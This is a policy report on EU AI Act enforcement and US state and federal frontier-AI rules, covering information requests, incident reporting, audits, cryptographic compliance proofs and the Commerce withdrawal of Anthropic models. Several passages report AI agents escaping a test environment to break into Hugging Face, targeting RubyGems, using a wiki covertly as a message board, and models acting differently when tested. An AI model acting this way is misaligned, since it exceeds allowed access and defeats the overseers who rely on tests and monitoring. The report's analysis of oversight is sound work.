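The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July. They provide for access through an API (a connection for sending queries to the model) and through source code and other technical means where necessary, according to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026) in *European Legal Update*. The law firm CMS reported that an earlier draft also named model weights and the computers that host the model. Access to weights would let experts search for suppressed abilities.

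Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. If the commitments address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

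The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can therefore be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies to every company with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to 15 per cent of its turnover, though the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

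The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for these offences, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all the offences it covers.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is a better source than the press reports that give other dates. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at a briefing on 1 September. That briefing probably explains the later date in some accounts.

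Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of questions in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One set went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security:

- how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
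- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of training content and some that had not answered informal questions. That figure probably applies to the copyright questions alone, although later reports often give it as the number of companies that received requests of any kind. Euractiv's account is more precise and draws directly on the interview.

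If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying, Euractiv reported. Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. She said the Office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It is unclear whether either company was also among the August recipients.

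By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

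The companies could argue that the Act exempts research and that the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in the EU, because the provider must then manage the model's risks even while using it for other purposes. The exemption would be a serious obstacle if the company had never released the model.

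### How the Office learned of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly and also told the AI Office. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI published the post before it notified the Office, but the notification date does not appear to be public.

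Article 55 required OpenAI to report a serious incident and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". This duty already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Code gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

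The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed an incident report.

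Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not, but Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report.

Under the current rule, the company decides whether an incident is serious, and it has reason to define "serious" narrowly. A duty to report every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to assess the harm first. The Office would receive more reports of minor incidents, but it could have started asking about RubyGems months earlier if OpenAI had known about the activity at the time.

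### Complaints and anonymous reports

The Office also has three channels through which outsiders and employees can report problems.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises directly | No |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Breaches by the model's provider | No |
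| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider, such as employees and contractors | Breaches involving models or AI systems within the Office's remit | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a downstream company must sign its complaint, explain why it qualifies and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission promises confidentiality, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the case. A small firm may hesitate to file a complaint against a supplier on which its whole product depends.

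A publisher that objects to a provider's copyright policy, or a company whose systems a model has attacked, has no dedicated complaints procedure unless it builds on that model. The downstream channel is open only to those who do, and the general tool excludes complaints about model providers' duties. Anyone else could still write to the Office.

The whistleblower tool may be more useful for finding safety failures, since employees often know about them long before customers do. The Commission launched it in November 2025, and shareholders and members of management bodies can use it as well as staff (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, so investigators do not have to rely on a single anonymous message.

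### Staff and procedural rules

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official gave Soares a similar figure, 38, for the AI safety team, and said that another 34 people worked in regulation and compliance and 145 in the whole Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

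Outside experts can help with testing, but few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. The Office's own staff must also read the replies to its requests, decide what to ask next and prepare cases that would survive a court challenge.

The procedural rules for models took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover evaluations, how the Commission opens and closes a case, how a provider can respond to preliminary findings and see the file, and how long the Commission has to impose a fine.

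On 12 October, the Commission published separate draft rules for AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model or integrated into very large platforms. It took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would get access to the case file only through outside advisers.

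Restarting the limitation period stops a company from escaping a fine by dragging out the investigation. But it also makes it easier for the Commission to investigate slowly, and after ten years a product may have gone through dozens of versions. The rules would work better if the Commission routinely ordered companies to preserve the version under investigation, as it ordered X to keep its records on Grok.

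The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, broadly supports the draft. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asks for equal treatment in the time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Stronger protection would matter most to small companies that depend on the business they are reporting.

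### Dialogue or early formal action

The Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. This approach makes sense because a company may share unfinished test results more readily if it does not expect them to appear in a case against it, and a small team can discuss a problem with several companies in the time it takes to prepare one fine.

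Formal action also carries political risks. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

Those who want early action argue that companies are now deciding how seriously to take the rules. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

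Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's duties taking effect. It fined nobody in the first year, but he thinks other platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission use its powers. He offers no measurements to support this, and the later record is mixed. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce risks properly, but that was almost three years after the duties began. Its investigation of X over Grok is still open.

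Early formal requests are easier to justify than early fines. The Office had already spent a year in dialogue with providers when it found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. A formal request has few drawbacks and does not prevent further talks. It also makes a false answer punishable, which matters when the regulator depends on a company's own account of an incident, as American regulators did after the Cruise crash.

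Evaluations need more staff, so the Office would have to limit them to a few models at first. Withdrawing a model from the EU market should be a last resort, because it would disrupt every European business that builds on the model and would not stop the developer from testing it elsewhere. Binding commitments on how developers isolate their tests and report escapes would address the summer's incidents more directly.

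## US rules for frontier developers and the June 2026 withdrawal of two models

The United States has no federal statute like the EU AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them. None of these laws expressly lets a state order a dangerous model off the market. In June 2026, however, the federal Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for 19 days.

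### Three similar state laws

California acted first, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) became the model for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Both use nearly the same definitions as California's.

A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The example model in the previous section, at 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall under the EU's strictest rules for models but not under these laws. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains a frontier model, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As with the EU's threshold, a model as capable as a frontier model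 could fall outside all three laws if it was trained with less computation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
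| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
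| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for the main fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Each law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models that only the company's own staff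 use.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

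The duty to report incidents is narrow. All three laws require a report when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or when the developer loses control of a model, but only if this causes death or injury. They also require a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm, or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights if nobody was hurt. Under these definitions, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' intrusion into Hugging Face only if the models had deceived the company to get out of their test environment.

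Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

New York's law was originally tougher. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before the state cut them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new office in the Department of Financial Services can still write further rules, and the law suggests that these might require developers to report more after an incident. New York could therefore close some of the gaps in its law without new legislation, as long as the rules stay within the statute.

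### Enforcing a company's own promises

Under all three laws, a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. This spares legislators from writing technical standards that might be out of date within a year, but it also lets each company set the standard it is held to.

Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test whether the final version of every model can help people make biological weapons. An employee reports that the developer tested an early version, trained the model for another month and released it. The attorney general would need the framework in force on the release date, the test logs, the training records and the record of the release decision. If these show that nobody tested the final version, the developer clearly breached its framework. If the framework had promised only "appropriate evaluations before release", the same conduct might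 have been lawful.

Under these laws, a developer that makes precise commitments has more ways to break them, so a cautious lawyer may recommend vague ones. New York tries to limit this by requiring the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law does not include.

A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. In theory, it could relax a limit, release a model the next day and announce the change a month later. An attorney general could reply that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one. That seems the better reading, because the public cannot hold a company to a document it has not seen, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

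Getting evidence of what a developer did is harder than comparing it with the developer's framework. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. The states receive documents that the company wrote and reports of the few incidents that meet the legal definition. Otherwise they depend on leaks, outside researchers and the company's staff.

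California and Illinois therefore protect employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only those whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. Other staff may have protection under general whistleblower laws. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. California's SB 53 contains almost the same requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as going further. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

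The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. No enforcement action or court finding appears to have followed by early December.

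A court hearing such a case would have to decide whether to read an unclear promise against the company that wrote it. There is a good argument for doing so, because otherwise developers would gain from writing unclear promises. SB 53 excuses some misleading statements made in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still owe a fine.

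The fines are small for companies of this size. Three violations would cost a developer at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so it is much higher for the largest developers. A state lawsuit might still matter because the developer would have to hand over internal records, and customers and investors would read the result.

### What the Illinois audit covers

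Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. This requirement applies from January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the requirement unique.

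An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits from 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said this date would give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

The Illinois auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

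The law does not specify how deeply the auditor must look. Of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, they considered only the lower two feasible at the time. Applied to three invented promises, those two levels might work as follows:

| Promise in the framework | Evidence at the lowest level | Further evidence at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model for help with biological weapons before release | Test results and a sample of the model's answers | Logs linking the results to the version on sale |
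| Let only 40 named employees copy the weights | The written access policy | The access list and records of who used it |
| Let the head of safety stop a release | An interview with the head of safety | Minutes of release meetings and interviews with other staff |

The clause on access to materials seems broad enough for the second level. An auditor who stopped at the first level could certify a policy that nobody followed. Even the second level depends on the company not having falsified its records, and Illinois does not require auditors to be able to catch deliberate deception.

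Companies this large can afford the audits. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the second level costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. But a developer may release several models between yearly audits, so millions of people may have used a model before the auditor finds that the developer skipped a test.

The more basic limit is that the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework. A company that sets a dangerously high threshold and respects it can receive an entirely favourable audit. A federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), would go further by having independent, government-licensed organisations assess whether a "very large" developer's framework is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This assessment would be more useful, but someone would first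 have to define "acceptable", which all three states avoided.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some developers already let outsiders examine them voluntarily. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

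This matters for safety because a developer whose models improve twice as fast has about half as long to prepare for the next dangerous capability. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have found this from the published report alone, because the relevant data was inside the company.

The finding shows why regulators should not rely on a developer's own summaries, which are most of what California and New York will receive. It does not by itself establish a breach of SB 53, which excuses a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

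Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that can be met if the company either observes or expects a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed in current models. The filing came five days after METR's assessment, but the timing alone does not show that METR's work prompted it.

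Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the assessment, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since a description of how AI accelerates research is also partly a set of instructions. But the redaction is a serious weakness, because the company under review decided what readers could see, and they have to trust METR's judgement about the rest. METR disclosed how important the missing evidence was, so readers know that the published case has less support than the one METR examined.

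The same problem could arise in Illinois on a larger scale. The developer sends the state a redacted audit report, and officials who ask for access also get it "with redactions". The attorney general decides whether to sue but may know less than the auditor, who cannot impose a penalty. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

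A simple improvement would be to let a few officials read the full report at the developer's offices. Illinois already allows developers to require this of auditors and to limit their copying and note-taking.

### Who can be an independent auditor

In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it. According to the Daily Herald, legislators clarified the rules on auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns.

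The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year, so the auditor has a reason to describe a failure as a minor deviation. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the law does not expressly restrict what other services the auditing firm can sell the developer. A court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest, but the text leaves this open.

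Requiring expertise also makes it harder to find independent auditors. Auditors must have worked with specialists in frontier model safety. Many of those specialists have worked for the few companies that build these models, and some will own shares in them. A strict rule against past ties could leave too few auditors, but a loose one would let people audit their former colleagues. A reasonable compromise would be to require auditors to sell such shares and take no part in auditing a recent employer.

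Auditors also lack settled methods. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier models have no agreed standards yet. Kim and colleagues tested their own assurance process on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but both tools are far simpler than a frontier model, and they say the process needs larger and longer studies. If each auditor devises its own method, developers can choose the most lenient auditor. New York City's bias-audit law shows that a mandatory audit can reveal little when the auditor has that much freedom.

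### Proving compliance without revealing the model

Cryptography could ease part of the conflict between secrecy and inspection. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a system that produces such proofs for AI audits.

The method rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications:

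C(x, w) = y

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output and *w*, the secret, is the model's weights. The developer proves that it holds weights that turn *x* into *y*, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, don't fit this form easily, so the developer proves that each of these steps matches an entry in a table of correct answers.

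The developer must also commit to the model's weights in advance, for example by publishing a short code calculated from them that would change if the weights did. An auditor can then confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. Otherwise, the developer could show the auditor a safer model than the one it sells. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the similar case of Volkswagen, which programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests.

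Proving every answer would take a great deal of computation, so an auditor might check a random sample. If a developer secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, an auditor who checked 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching it. The developer must not know in advance which requests the auditor will choose.

The technique is not ready for frontier models. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their system on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, a small image-recognition network. Some methods for language models need less computation, but they generally offer a statistical check or rely on several parties not colluding.

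Even a perfect proof would cover only calculations. If a program can score the answers, a proof could show that a particular model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but not that these were the right requests to test or that the head of safety was free to stop a release. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so proof that the tested model is the one in use does not guarantee that it will behave as it did in the test.

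### How Commerce took two models off the market

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national-security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies would then design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. Developers would give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before its release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

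Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone because it could not check its users' nationality at scale. One of the models was Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July.

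The order rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both parties are in the United States (a "deemed export"). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the regulations are a poor fit for chatbots. A model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, so a foreign customer has only potential access to any controlled information they might contain. Commerce's own export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release.

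The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. But the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

The government acted because of security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a standard the models had failed to meet or explained what had changed by 1 July. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare in June 2026, called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts.

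Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI agreed to this without a formal order. When a company agrees to such a request, courts have no order to review.

### Was it right to act this way?

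Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, regardless of the executive order's wording. The Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in a June post. Participation is formally voluntary, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight has a strong reason to take part.

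There is a good case for some emergency power over models, because a new model can reach millions of people within days, while a state lawsuit over a safety framework could take years. The EU can order a withdrawal, but only from its own market. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment had found to pose unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

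The June order met neither of his conditions, as far as the public record shows. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court at the time. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a response to a dangerous capability or part of a dispute with a particular company. That includes other developers that want to avoid the same treatment.

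Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. American criminals can misuse a model that is too good at hacking as easily as foreign criminals can. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the order would have left the model available to every American while shutting out foreign hospitals and banks. The order's wording was based on what export law covers, not on an assessment of who posed a risk.

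Just Security criticises the June executive order more broadly for relying on executive discretion, bypassing ordinary rulemaking and avoiding the courts as far as possible. Rulemaking would have been too slow for an emergency in June, but that does not excuse its absence afterwards. California's power to suspend driverless-car permits shows that a regulator can act immediately and still be limited to stated grounds and subject to a later hearing.

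Stratfor warns that federal limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. The interruption lasted only nineteen days, but a foreign company may hesitate to build its product on a model that Washington can switch off without notice. Stratfor's warning is a prediction, and nobody appears to have measured how many customers changed suppliers. It is also more a reason to make interventions predictable than to rule them out.

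The Trump administration reportedly finalised its framework for "covered frontier models" in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government published the tasks in its hacking test, developers could train their models to fail them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried officials most. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the score at which a model becomes subject to limits, the deadline for officials to decide, the permitted reasons for delaying a release and the way to appeal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the planned test could support a workable mandatory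 system because it would let officials measure when a model had become dangerous. A developer or a judge could then compare the decision with the test result, which nobody outside the government appears able to do for the order of 12 June.
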